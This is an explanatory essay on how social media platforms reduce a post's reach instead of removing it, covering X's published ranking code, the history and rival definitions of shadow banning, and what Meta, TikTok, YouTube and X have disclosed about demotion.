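# Reducing a post's reach versus removing it, and why covert influence is harder to hold to account

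## How a feed decides who sees a post

A social media platform controls whether a post stays up and how many people it shows the post to. Content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules, can mean removing a post or showing it to fewer people. Public argument about moderation has mostly concerned deletions and bans. Since about 2018, though, the large platforms have routinely reduced the reach of posts, and outsiders know much less about how they do this.

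A platform can delete a video that promotes a fake cure for diabetes, or it can leave the video up and stop recommending it. If the platform deletes the video, the person who posted it typically gets a message naming the broken rule, and there is a decision to appeal against. Anyone who follows an old link finds the video gone. If the platform only stops recommending the video, the link still works, the video stays on its author's page, and friends can comment. But it gets forty views where it might have had forty thousand, and since the author gets no message, it looks to them as if people found the video dull.

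Removal means deleting a post or suspending an account. Reduction means leaving content up but lowering its reach, the number of people the platform shows it to. People often call reduction a shadow ban when nobody tells the author, though they disagree about what the term covers.

### From a pool of candidates to a ranked feed

A chronological feed of posts from the accounts a reader follows gives the platform little room to reduce a post's reach, because a reader who scrolls far enough will see every post. A recommendation feed selects a small number of posts from millions, and a post can drop out at any step of that selection.

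The fullest public description of such a feed comes from X, formerly Twitter, which has released much of the code behind its main feed, "For You". According to the documentation for its May 2026 release (X, 2026), when a reader opens the app, the system fetches the reader's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the reader follows. It then gathers candidates from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across all of X for posts by strangers. The search turns the reader and every post into lists of numbers and keeps the posts whose numbers best match the reader's, so a stranger's post that misses this cut is never scored.

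A round of filters follows. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and anything from authors or containing words that the reader has muted. What remains goes to a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For each post it estimates the probability that this particular reader will take each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome ones, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering. Four are not: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. The system then combines the estimates into one number:

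score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The system scores each post using positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for hostile ones. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and changes the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A last filter drops posts that are deleted, spam, violent or gory.

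The May documentation gave the formula without the weights. X published working weights in August, and according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. Suppose a like has weight 1, a copied link 40 and a report −100 (the last figure is invented, like the probabilities that follow). If a reader has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the post scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the platform then judges the post dubious and cuts its score to a tenth, it scores 0.02. If the lowest-scoring post in this reader's feed has 0.05, the penalised post no longer appears. For a reader with a strong interest in the subject, the same post might have scored 1 before the penalty, and at 0.10 it still appears. A penalty that looks mild and continuous inside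 the system can therefore make a post disappear almost entirely for most readers and change nothing for a few.

To decide which posts are dubious, the platform generally uses a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already judged and then estimates whether a new post belongs in some category. X's May release included such a service for detecting spam, sorting posts by category and enforcing policy. The platform can use a classifier's estimate at any step of the pipeline.

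| Step | What the verdict can change | What follows for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The system leaves the post out of the pool | Readers never get it as a recommendation, however far they scroll |
| Predicting | The model takes the verdict as one more input | Its predicted engagement may fall, by an amount nobody set by hand |
| Scoring | The system subtracts a penalty or multiplies by a fraction | It sinks for most readers and survives for the keenest |
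| Ordering | A rule holds the post below a certain position | Only patient readers come across it |
| Final filtering | The system drops a post that had won a place | It disappears from the feed despite a high score |

These are possibilities, and no platform has documented using all of them. X documents the final filter. It also states that it has removed hand-made features from its relevance model, which would be evidence against the second row for X. The evidence for YouTube comes from *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022), a study of reduction by a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell. YouTube first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred and then ranks those, and Gillespie points out that a platform can exclude a video in the first step or rank it lower in the second. It can also do either for only some users, based on age, region or search history. Twitter did roughly this with misleading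 posts about COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, when followers still saw the posts but their visibility elsewhere on the service fell.

Published code is limited evidence of what a live feed does. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that X's January release did little for anyone trying to understand how X works now. The model that X released in May is a miniature with two layers. The August release went further, adding the weights and, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*, the code that filters problematic content.

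### From the twit bit to the borderline classifier

Hiding people's posts without telling them is much older than ranked feeds. In the mid-1980s, some bulletin board systems, the dial-up forums that preceded the web, had a setting called a "twit bit". When an operator switched it on for a troublesome user, that user could still read the public discussions and post messages, but no other member saw them. The phrase "shadow ban" probably comes from moderators at the comedy site Something Awful, who briefly used a similar feature in 2001.

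In 2006 Michael Pryor of Fog Creek Software explained why the company had built invisible posts into FogBugz, its project-management program. Only the person who wrote such a post could see it. A troll whom nobody answers cannot start a fight and eventually leaves. A spammer who comes back to check finds the advertisement still in place and has no reason to post it again. The method depended entirely on concealment. An open ban invites the banned person to return under another name, and Pryor wanted a measure that gave its target nothing to react to.

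The same property makes mistakes hard to correct. One Reddit user spent about a year under an accidental shadow ban, writing comments that nobody else could see. Reddit restored the comments in 2019, after the user found out and contacted support.

Reduction on today's large platforms has a different origin. Engineers who ran recommendation systems had long ranked spam, duplicates and clickbait lower to keep feeds pleasant, and Gillespie argues that platforms then used the same tools against harmful content. Facebook mentioned showing fewer hoaxes as early as 2015. In May 2018 it announced that it would reduce the spread of content that was misleading or harmful but broke no rule. YouTube followed in January 2019 with a policy on "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and gave flat-earth claims as an example. The title of its announcement was about improving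 recommendations.

Facebook and YouTube both used classifiers to find borderline posts. As far as Gillespie could establish, Facebook reused its removal classifiers, taking down posts with very high scores and reducing the reach of those that scored just below that. YouTube trained a separate classifier on the judgments of thousands of paid raters, who used the same manual that Google gives to people who assess its search results.

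By 2021, reduction had become more common than removal in at least one area, COVID-19 misinformation on Facebook. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, cites Facebook's own count of over 18 million instances removed and more than 167 million pieces of content labelled and reduced. That is about nine reductions for every removal, though the two counts may not use the same unit.

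The twit bit was an on/off switch that one person set for another. A borderline classifier instead estimates whether each post is borderline, and its effect on reach can vary by degree. A platform with a ranked feed does not need to build a way to hide this reduction, because every post's reach already varies for reasons its author cannot see.

### Zuckerberg's engagement curve

Facebook's best-known explanation for hiding some posts rather than changing its rules to delete them comes from a November 2018 note by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. Zuckerberg wrote that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more, on average, with content as it gets close to the line, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. He said this applied to almost every category of content, including photos just short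 of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech.

Zuckerberg claimed that posts attract more engagement on average as they get closer to the line between allowed and forbidden content. If so, a feed that ranks by engagement gives the most reach to posts just within the line, and authors learn to write them. Deleting a wider range of content moves the line, but posts just within the new line still get the most reach. Facebook's remedy was to multiply each post's reach by a factor that shrinks faster than engagement grows as posts approach the line, so that fewer people see the posts closest to it.

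How strongly this counts against stricter rules depends on why *E* climbs. If people are drawn to posts because they are nearly forbidden, a stricter rule moves the peak to the new line without lowering it. If people are drawn to lurid material whether or not it is nearly forbidden, the posts just inside a stricter line will be milder, get less engagement and probably do less harm. Zuckerberg asserted the first explanation, citing internal research but giving no figures. Gillespie observes that the two graphs in Zuckerberg's note look mathematical but are not. He doubts the theory of taste behind them, and notes that it suits Facebook to treat the surge of demand as human nature when Facebook's own ranking rewards it.

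More recent evidence supports Zuckerberg's premise that engagement is a poor guide to what people want to see. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study found that X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest and fills feeds accordingly. The finding does not show whether engagement peaks at the edge of the rules, wherever a platform puts them.

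Zuckerberg wanted demotion to discourage people from making provocative posts, but a penalty discourages best when people know what earned it. An author who sees only that a post did poorly may be slow to learn why, or may draw the wrong conclusion. By Facebook's own reasoning, then, telling authors about demotions should have made the demotions more effective.

### What platforms gain, and what nobody can see

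Platforms have some reasons for preferring reduction that they do not announce publicly. Gillespie talked informally with a dozen or more employees of five major platforms and agreed not to attribute what they told him, so readers cannot check who said what. He heard that reduction is politically safer than removal, because conservative critics protest loudly when a platform takes their posts down. He adds that a platform that reduces a post's reach can keep earning money from people who seek the content out. It can also act against material it considers bad but cannot yet define. When he wrote, companies did not count reductions in their transparency reports.

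People can see that a post has been removed, but not that it reached fewer people than it might have, and Gillespie argues that there is no "normal" reach to compare it with. Who sees a post tomorrow depends on who happened to see it today, what else people posted that hour, and the news. To measure a reduction, an author would need to know the post's counterfactual reach (the reach it would have had if the platform hadn't intervened), which nobody observes directly, not even the platform.

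A post's low position in the feed does not show that anyone moderated it. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment on X which found that the algorithmic feed demoted traditional news outlets and showed more conservative and activist posts. That pattern could come from a deliberate penalty on news or from a model that predicts readers will react less to news, and a newspaper could not tell which from its own view counts.

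Platforms' own success figures are hard to verify. In 2019 YouTube reported an average 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube itself determines what counts as borderline, so outsiders have almost no way to confirm the number.

Pryor hid posts on purpose, having worked out that people do not fight what they do not notice. A modern platform and the algorithm that ranks its feed are both optimizing systems, meaning that they select actions by how well those actions score on an objective. If complaints, appeals and departures lower an action's score, would such a system drift towards hidden measures without anyone intending it? If so, how could an author, a researcher or a regulator tell?

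## Removal, downranking, delisting and shadow bans told apart

Removal takes a post off the platform, while downranking, delisting and shadow bans leave it up. Downranking, also called demotion, lowers a post's score so that it appears further down a feed or page of results, or drops off the end. Delisting excludes a post or account from a surface such as search, recommendations or a hashtag page, however high its score, though the post may still be widely seen elsewhere.

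Tumblr once practised a pure form of delisting. Gillespie writes that people could post pornographic pictures and tag them #porn, but a search for #porn returned no results. Reddit's "quarantine" delists a whole community for people who don't already subscribe to it. Reddit never shows them the community's posts on the front page, in search results or as recommendations.

How much reach an account loses through delisting depends on where it is delisted. Being left out of the suggestions shown as someone types a name has little effect, but disappearing from search can be much worse. *Shadowbanning* (2024), an overview for information-systems researchers, classes it as "hard" moderation, along with account suspension, on the ground that where posts attract attention only briefly, hiding one during that time amounts to a suspension.

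A platform can limit a post's reach by degrees. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, the company may rank a rule-breaking post lower among replies, exclude it from search results, trends and recommended notifications, remove it from the For You and Following timelines, or make it discoverable only on its author's profile. It may also switch off likes, replies and reposts, which probably lowers reach indirectly. A post restricted to its author's profile is still up, but few people will see it if the profile gets few visitors.

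### Reach and notice

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical manual for a public database of moderation decisions, lists removal, demotion, age limits, restrictions on interaction and labels together as visibility restrictions. This grouping makes sense as a description of reach, because removal is the greatest possible loss of reach. But the list covers only what happens to the post, not whether the platform tells anyone. A platform can technically combine any loss of reach with any amount of notice.

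| Measure | Platform tells nobody | Platform tells the author | Platform tells author and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Only the author can still see the comment | The author gets a message about the deletion | A notice stands where the post was |
| Delisting | The post is missing from a hashtag page, and its author doesn't know | The author gets a message that search excludes the account | The platform announces that it has quarantined a community |
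| Downranking | The score falls and no message goes out | The author gets a statement of reasons | A label on the post announces its reduced reach |

Platforms can demote posts openly. In April 2023, Twitter announced in *Freedom of speech, not reach* an update to how it restricted the reach of tweets, a practice it also called "visibility filtering". It then began to label some of the affected tweets. Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* quotes the label as "Visibility limited: this tweet may violate Twitter's rules against hateful conduct." Authors and viewers both see the label, and authors can appeal. X later extended the labels to its policies on abuse and harassment, civic integrity and violent content, according to its *California Terms of Service Report*.

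Readers learn less from a label of this kind than it seems, because the label is on the post itself, so people from whom X kept the post never see the label either. Gillespie makes a similar point about Reddit. He considers its quarantines more explicit and transparent than reduction at YouTube or Facebook, but users outside a quarantined community may not know why some things have stopped appearing on their front page.

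Platforms can also delete content secretly. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Étienne Brown describes a case in which a user comments on somebody else's post and the platform hides the comment from everyone else without telling the user. By the strict definition this isn't quite removal, since the commenter can still see the comment.

Deletion is hard to keep secret for long. In *An end to shadow banning?*, a legal analysis, Leerssen (2023) points out that a hidden deletion stops all likes, views and replies at once, which any author with a following will notice. The author can then log out or ask a friend to check whether the post is visible. A demoted post still gets some views and likes, and its author has no comparable way to check.

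Some research does not separate the effect of limiting a post's reach from the effect of telling the user. *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* uses an economic model to compare hiding content without the user's knowledge to removing it with the user's knowledge. Neither option covers a post that stays up with reduced reach and a label saying so. A difference between the two options therefore should not be read as the effect of reducing reach in general.

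### Rival definitions of a shadow ban

In July 2018 Vice News reported that some senior Republicans no longer appeared in Twitter's automatic search suggestions, and President Trump accused the company of "SHADOW BANNING" them. The blog post *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) quotes a reply from two Twitter executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour. They defined a shadow ban as deliberately making someone's content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. They wrote that Twitter did not shadow ban, but that it did "rank tweets and search results."

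Under this definition, a platform shadow bans someone only if it deliberately makes their content undiscoverable to everyone except them, without their knowledge. If any of these conditions fails, the platform can truthfully say that it has not shadow banned anyone. A restriction caused by a coding mistake doesn't count because it isn't deliberate. A tweet ranked so low that no follower scrolls to it is still discoverable on the author's profile. An account missing from search suggestions may still appear in search results, which is what Twitter said had happened to the Republicans.

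Twitter's narrow sense of "shadow banning" is the old forum sense, not one it invented to get out of trouble. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, uses the term in roughly the same way. Critics in 2018 meant something else. The blogger objected that low-ranked tweets might not show up at all, and that people don't realize others can't see their tweets because they still see them in their own timelines.

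*Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022) examines what people mean by the word. Nicholas, a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, reported on a survey of more than a thousand US social media users and on three dozen interviews. Some interviewees believed a platform had shadow banned them, and others worked for platforms designing moderation policies. Nearly one in ten of the users surveyed believed they had been shadow banned. Interviewees used the word when posts didn't appear under a hashtag, a name disappeared from search suggestions, or an algorithm ranked someone's posts lower. Nicholas therefore proposed defining shadow banning broadly, as a platform hiding a user's content or making it less visible without informing the user. He also thought that when platforms denied shadow banning, their denials were probably true under their own narrow definition.

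Leerssen defines a shadow ban slightly differently, as a moderation sanction that the affected user is unable to detect. If a platform deletes a popular video and sends no message, that is a shadow ban under Nicholas's definition, because the platform hid the video without telling its author, but not under Leerssen's, because the author can see that the video is gone. Leerssen's definition better explains why reduction causes most of the argument, but it makes whether something counts as a shadow ban depend on how skilled the author is at checking.

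Brown would give up the term altogether, because its vagueness helps platforms to deny what they do. He speaks of hidden moderation, which requires three things:

1. The platform limits the spread of a piece of content.
2. It does so because it deems the content undesirable, or in breach or near-breach of its moderation policies.
3. It doesn't notify the author.

The second condition separates moderation from ordinary ranking. Recommendation systems hold back many posts simply because they predict that few people will be interested, and Brown doesn't count those. He counts only penalties applied by a human moderator or a model used for moderation. His concept is cleaner than Nicholas's but harder to apply from outside the platform. An author knows whether a message arrived and can sometimes show that a post has disappeared from search, but the reason is in the platform's own records.

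At the other extreme, a shadow ban need not be secret under Florida law. Florida Statutes' *Unlawful acts and practices by social media platforms* (2021) defines a shadow ban as any action by a platform to limit or eliminate the exposure of a user or a user's posts, and the term "includes" acts that are not readily apparent to the user. It also forbids platforms to shadow ban users without notifying them, which makes sense only if a platform can announce a shadow ban.

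The difference between the definitions still affects how to read what platforms publish. On a help page about myths, X says "we don't shadow ban! Ever." It adds that it does rank posts, and that people can always see posts from those they follow. Yet X's list of enforcement options includes removing a post from the Following timeline. Both statements can be true if being able to see a post includes going to its author's profile to look for it. The 2018 statement included this qualification in brackets, acknowledging that readers might have to do "more work to find them", but the help page now omits it.

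None of this shows that X hides penalties from authors today. If X labels every restricted post, it doesn't shadow ban on Nicholas's definition either. But the denial can't settle whether X hides penalties, because on the 2018 definition it would still be true if X demoted thousands of posts and told nobody. Leerssen makes the same criticism of the original statement, which left unclear whether Twitter used measures such as downranking without notice.

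### Reduced compared with what?

All the broader definitions assume that someone can tell when a platform has reduced a post's reach. This is difficult in a ranked feed, where moving one post up moves another down and the system treats every post differently. Unlike a deleted post, which was up before, a low-ranked post had no natural position from which the platform lowered it. Gillespie makes one version of this objection in remarking that no "normal" reach exists. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin, whom Leerssen quotes, puts it in terms of rights: "What level of algorithmic visibility does anyone have a right to?" Other scholars make the same objection to laws against "amplification", which would need a baseline for excessive reach.

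Leerssen replies that the difficulty comes from thinking of the ranking algorithm as one thing, when it has many parts with different jobs. According to Facebook's published description of its News Feed, the system gathers posts and scores them by expected engagement, much as X's does, and then runs "integrity processes", which check for problems such as spam and borderline content and can lower the score. Leerssen proposes to call a post demoted when a platform lowers the engagement score it has already given the post, for a reason other than engagement. The baseline is then the post's earlier score in the platform's own system, so identifying a demotion doesn't require a theory of how much reach anyone deserves.

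This lets a platform say whether it demoted a post. It doesn't say how much reach the post lost. Write *s* for the score before the penalty, *m* for the fraction by which the system multiplies it, and *c* for the lowest score that still earns a place in a particular reader's feed. The penalty costs the post that reader exactly when

*m* × *s* < *c* ≤ *s*

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on *c*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose, for simplicity, that a post has the same score for every reader, and a penalty halves that score from 0.80 to 0.40. If 700 readers have feeds that cut off at 0.55 and 300 have feeds that cut off at 0.35, all 1,000 would have seen the post without the penalty. With the penalty, only the 300 see it, a loss of 70%.

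Suppose big news the next day brings stronger competition, and both cut-offs rise by 0.10, to 0.65 and 0.45. The post would still have reached all 1,000 readers without the penalty, but with it the post reaches nobody. On a quiet day, with cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.15, the penalty does not reduce the post's reach. The same halving can therefore remove anything from none of a post's reach to all of it, so even if the platform disclosed the size of the penalty, the author would not know how much reach the post had lost.

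Facebook's downranking sometimes had little effect, though the company didn't intend this. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation of leaked documents, reports that Facebook could halve the score of a post its algorithms flagged as bad, which pushed most such posts well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a user's feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The posts that most needed demoting were presumably among those the penalty affected least.

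Leerssen advises against exempting trivial demotions, such as those that reduce a post's reach by 1%, from any duty to notify, because nobody can calculate that percentage reliably. Comparing demoted and untouched posts from the same account would give a rough estimate at best.

His reply works well for a penalty applied to a finished score. He admits that it works less well when the platform changes how it calculates the score. His example is Facebook's emoji reactions. For some years the company treated each reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook finally set the angry face's weight to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence. Many posts lost reach, but Facebook had not demoted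 any of them by Leerssen's definition.

Leerssen still thinks the distinction is worth keeping, because platforms can easily single out one speaker with a penalty but not by changing a ranking weight, such as how much an angry-face reaction counts. He also expects that if the law regulates only penalties, platforms may move their most controversial measures to parts of the system that the law doesn't cover. For instance, they could give a classifier's verdict to the ranking model as one more input. The model would then produce a single score, with no earlier, higher score for comparison. An engineer could still calculate a comparison score, but only by running the model again with that input blank.

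### Hard cases

The table applies the wording of four definitions to awkward cases. In each the post remains visible on its author's profile.

| Case | Twitter, 2018 | Nicholas | Brown | Florida, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post nobody likes | No | Depends on the baseline | No | Arguably |
| A published rule, applied without notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unannounced penalty on every post with a link | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
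| A software fault | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A label announcing reduced reach | No | No | No | Yes |

A post that nobody likes gets little reach because the system predicts, correctly, that people will ignore it. By Leerssen's baseline, this post has not been downranked, since no part of the system lowered its score after the prediction. The baseline is harder to apply when readers dislike the author rather than the post. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* explains that if someone posts to a number of accounts and they respond by blocking or muting that person, X treats this as a strong signal when ranking the person's posts. This could be a forecast that other readers won't want the posts either, or a penalty for bad behaviour. X puts the explanation under the heading "Quality and safety ranking", which covers both.

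A platform can publish a rule for reducing the reach of certain content without telling authors when it applies the rule to their posts. TikTok states that it keeps some videos out of its For You feed and may make them harder to find in search. Brown counts such cases as hidden moderation if the author gets no message, and this seems right. Authors who know the rule can guess when it applies to them, but classifiers make mistakes, and if one misjudges a harmless video, its author has no reason to suspect that the platform has reduced its reach.

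A penalty on every post with a link treats all authors alike and may have nothing to do with harm. A platform might impose it because links take people elsewhere; X has faced criticism over posts linking to rival networks. Under Leerssen's approach, the penalty is a demotion if the system lowers the score of anything containing a link, but not if the model has merely learned that people react less to such posts. It is unclear whether the penalty meets Brown's second condition, because the platform may well find links undesirable, but a product team that wants to keep people on the site is not obviously moderating anything. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the grounds for a restriction as illegality or incompatibility with the platform's terms. A link to a newspaper is usually neither illegal nor against the terms, so a platform might argue that it has no legal duty to explain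 the penalty to the author.

Definitions of shadow banning differ on whether a software fault counts, because some require intent. Twitter attributed the missing search suggestions of 2018 to a fault that affected hundreds of thousands of accounts, including those of Democratic politicians, MobileSyrup reported. TikTok also blamed a technical glitch when views of videos tagged #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd fell sharply. If these explanations are true, neither case was a shadow ban under Twitter's definition or hidden moderation under Brown's. The people affected still lost reach without being told, as they would have under a hidden penalty. A definition that requires intent also gives platforms a reason to blame faults, so *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) tested statistically how plausible Twitter's claims of "bugs" were.

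Only Florida's definition counts a restriction announced by a label as a shadow ban, so it is the least useful of the four for studying secrecy. But platforms can disclose a restriction in more or less detail. Users can learn from X's label that a restriction exists and which rule is behind it, but not which of the listed restrictions X has applied or how much reach was lost. Fortune (2023) quoted a vaguer message that X sent to some account holders, saying that their accounts potentially contained sensitive media and that their reach "may also be restricted", for instance in search results and both timelines. A recipient can't tell from this message whether X has hidden the account from search.

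## What platforms have disclosed about reducing reach

Most of what outsiders know about reach reduction comes from the companies that practise it. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X publish rules on it, and X has published much of its ranking code. A hack in 2020 and a change of owner in 2022 revealed some of Twitter's internal account flags. Instagram and X now show users some of what their systems have recorded about them. Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the EU have filed their moderation decisions in a public database.

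### Meta's shrinking list of demotions

Since 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has summed up its approach as "remove, reduce, inform". It deletes posts that break its rules, shows fewer people the posts it considers problematic but permissible, and adds context to others. Meta published its list of demoted content in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021).

The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that the list grew at first and then shrank. In December 2021 Meta added demotions for posts that its systems rated as likely to be bullying, incitement or spam. It stopped demoting news articles without a byline in 2022, borderline posts about vaccines in June 2023 and low-quality videos in October 2023. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines at once, including those on ad farms, sensationalist health content, pages predicted to be spam and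 posts by repeat rule-breakers.

In several earlier log entries, Meta wrote that it no longer reduced the reach of the content. It gave no reason for dropping thirteen of the fourteen guidelines it removed in 2025, so readers can't be certain that the demotions themselves have ended, though they probably have. The log has been wrong before. In October 2024, Meta added that it had not used its demotion on fake accounts since 2022 and that the log had omitted the change, which means that for about two years its published rules included a demotion it no longer applied.

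Meta removed borderline content from its list of demoted content in October 2023, because it had moved such content to "a personalized ranking approach". According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the company now makes these posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. Zuckerberg's 2018 curve, which penalised a post more the closer it came to being prohibited, is therefore no longer a public rule for everyone's feed. A sexually suggestive photo may keep its full reach among some readers and lose most of it among others. Personalization also makes the reduction harder to recognise, since predicting what a particular reader dislikes is very close to ordinary ranking.

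On 7 January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported, from sources and an internal document, that Meta had also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation. The company's own analyses had found that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Meta's blog post mentioned demotion in two sentences near the end. There the company said it was ending most demotions based only on its systems' predictions that a post might break the rules, but it did not specify which demotions.

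*Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, which Meta updated in April 2025, states that Meta will stop demoting fact-checked content for people in the United States, though it may still demote certain hoaxes, such as commercial ones. Outside the United States, the old penalties remain. A post that fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false may get less distribution, and Meta keeps it out of recommendations and attaches a notice. If someone repeatedly posts false or altered content, Meta moves all their posts lower for 90 days, and lower still if they continue.

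It is unclear how long this will last outside the United States. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its foreign fact-checking contracts to the end of 2026. Meta also plans to expand Community Notes, which users write, to other countries, and has asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, what to consider when deciding whether to leave a country out. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* quotes Meta's promise that the notes "won't impact who can see the content". But Platformer adds that people tend to interact less with a post that has a note, so the ranking system shows it to fewer people anyway.

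Meta's demotion of fact-checked misinformation, which it has abandoned in the United States, was one of its more open demotions. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes warning labels on the demoted posts and notifications to people and page administrators. The company's general page on demotion does not mention notifying authors whose posts a classifier has judged likely to break a rule.

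### TikTok, YouTube and X

For each topic, TikTok's community guidelines distinguish content it deletes from content it only keeps out of the For You feed. Since 2024, an account that repeatedly posts videos ineligible for the feed can become temporarily ineligible too. YouTube has published less about its borderline policy, mostly examples instead of a list. In 2021 it announced a target of keeping recommended borderline videos below 0.5% of all views. Because the target is a share of total views, YouTube could meet it without revealing what happens to any one video.

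X has used the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach" since 2023. It told Singapore's regulator that the approach moved it away from "a binary take down/leave up approach". In a progress report later in 2023, X said it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct. It had also extended its restricted-reach labels to posts that interfere with elections, but Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* found that X has since replaced that policy's wording on labels and restricted reach with text about Community Notes. According to Platformer, X has never downranked posts for having a note. User-written notes have therefore replaced some uses of demotion at both Meta and X.

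### What X's published code leaves out

X's releases of ranking code disclose more than anything another large platform has published, but each has left out different things. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* described the 2023 release as "missing specifics", namely key parameters, features and model weights. Readers found the most useful numbers in an accompanying readme file, which showed that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

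X published a large update to its code in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source or to something X had not released. They counted thirteen places where running code depended on something missing. All thirty ranking weights defaulted to zero, with the real values kept elsewhere, and the models that score posts were also missing.

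The most important gap for hidden reduction is in how posts are labelled. X had begun using Grok, its own language model, to label posts as spam, "slop", low quality, violent and so on, and four filters could then drop posts based on those labels. Anyone could read the filters, but the release did not include the prompts or definitions Grok uses to label posts. Bekavac and Mayer warn against inferring a label's criteria from its name. They give the example of Muse, Meta's AI agent, which reports that a "safety blocklist" has blocked certain addresses, including those of the New York Times and the BBC.

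The default numbers in X's code may not be the ones it uses. By default, the 2025 system multiplied a reply's score by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the reader did not follow the author, which left 0.5625 of the original. X can override both factors when the system runs, so an auditor reading the code could see how the score was reduced but not by how much in practice.

In the code X released, Bekavac and Mayer found remnants of 2023 filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. They traced the connections and found that the 2025 timeline never reached this code, so it doesn't prove that X was suppressing links to its rivals. X may still penalise links in another way, such as through the ranking model, which it left out of the release.

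X changed its approach again in 2026. In January, Musk promised to publish new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Larger releases followed in May and on 13 August. Slashdot reports that the August release made the codebase ten to fifteen times larger, and quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, saying that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. This time X included the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) reports that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0.

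The August release therefore fills at least one of the thirteen gaps. Bekavac and Mayer published their audit in November 2026 but worked from the 2025 code, so their list does not describe what is missing now. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code X publishes is the code it runs, which is a more basic problem.

### Account flags exposed in 2020 and 2022

On 15 July 2020, attackers tricked their way into Twitter's internal tools and posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others. Screenshots of the staff control panel that circulated at the same time showed account tags reading "Trends Blacklist" and "Search Blacklist". Two years earlier, Twitter's executives had written that the company did not shadow ban.

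The screenshots showed that Twitter had tags for delisting whole accounts, in addition to whatever it did to individual posts. They didn't show how many accounts were tagged, why, or how the tags affected their reach.

The next disclosure came after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He gave several journalists access to internal records, including employees' messages, which they published as the Twitter Files. On 8 December one of them, Bari Weiss, posted images of the control panel for particular accounts. They showed that Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed COVID-19 lockdowns, was on the trends blacklist. The talk-show host Dan Bongino was on the search blacklist, and the activist Charlie Kirk's account was tagged "Do Not Amplify". Employees called the practice visibility filtering. A group of senior staff handled the most sensitive decisions about prominent accounts.

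Weiss and many Republicans took this as proof that Twitter had secretly suppressed conservatives for their politics. The documents show that Twitter did limit the reach of some prominent conservative accounts, and the account holders learned of it from the published files. But the images aren't enough to tell whether political bias was the reason. The journalists published selected examples, with no count of how many accounts on the left and the right had the same tags, or how often each group broke the rules. If Twitter had tagged 2% of prominent accounts on both sides, someone choosing examples could still have filled a long thread with conservatives.

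The files show that Twitter's 2018 denial of shadow banning was a very poor guide to what it did, but they don't quite show that the denial was a lie. Under Twitter's narrow definition, an account missing from trends was not shadow banned, because its followers could still see it. Bekavac and Mayer found the DoNotAmplify tag still among the safety labels that X carried over from the 2023 code into the 2025 release, with nothing to show what triggers it.

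### What users can see about their own accounts

Instagram's Account Status is the best-studied attempt to tell people directly that their reach has been reduced. Since a 2023 update, it has let creators check whether their profile or posts break the app's recommendation guidelines, which would keep them off the Explore page and away from people who don't follow them. Creators can appeal. Account Status gives notice of delisting, but it would not show a creator that a post had been ranked lower in existing followers' feeds.

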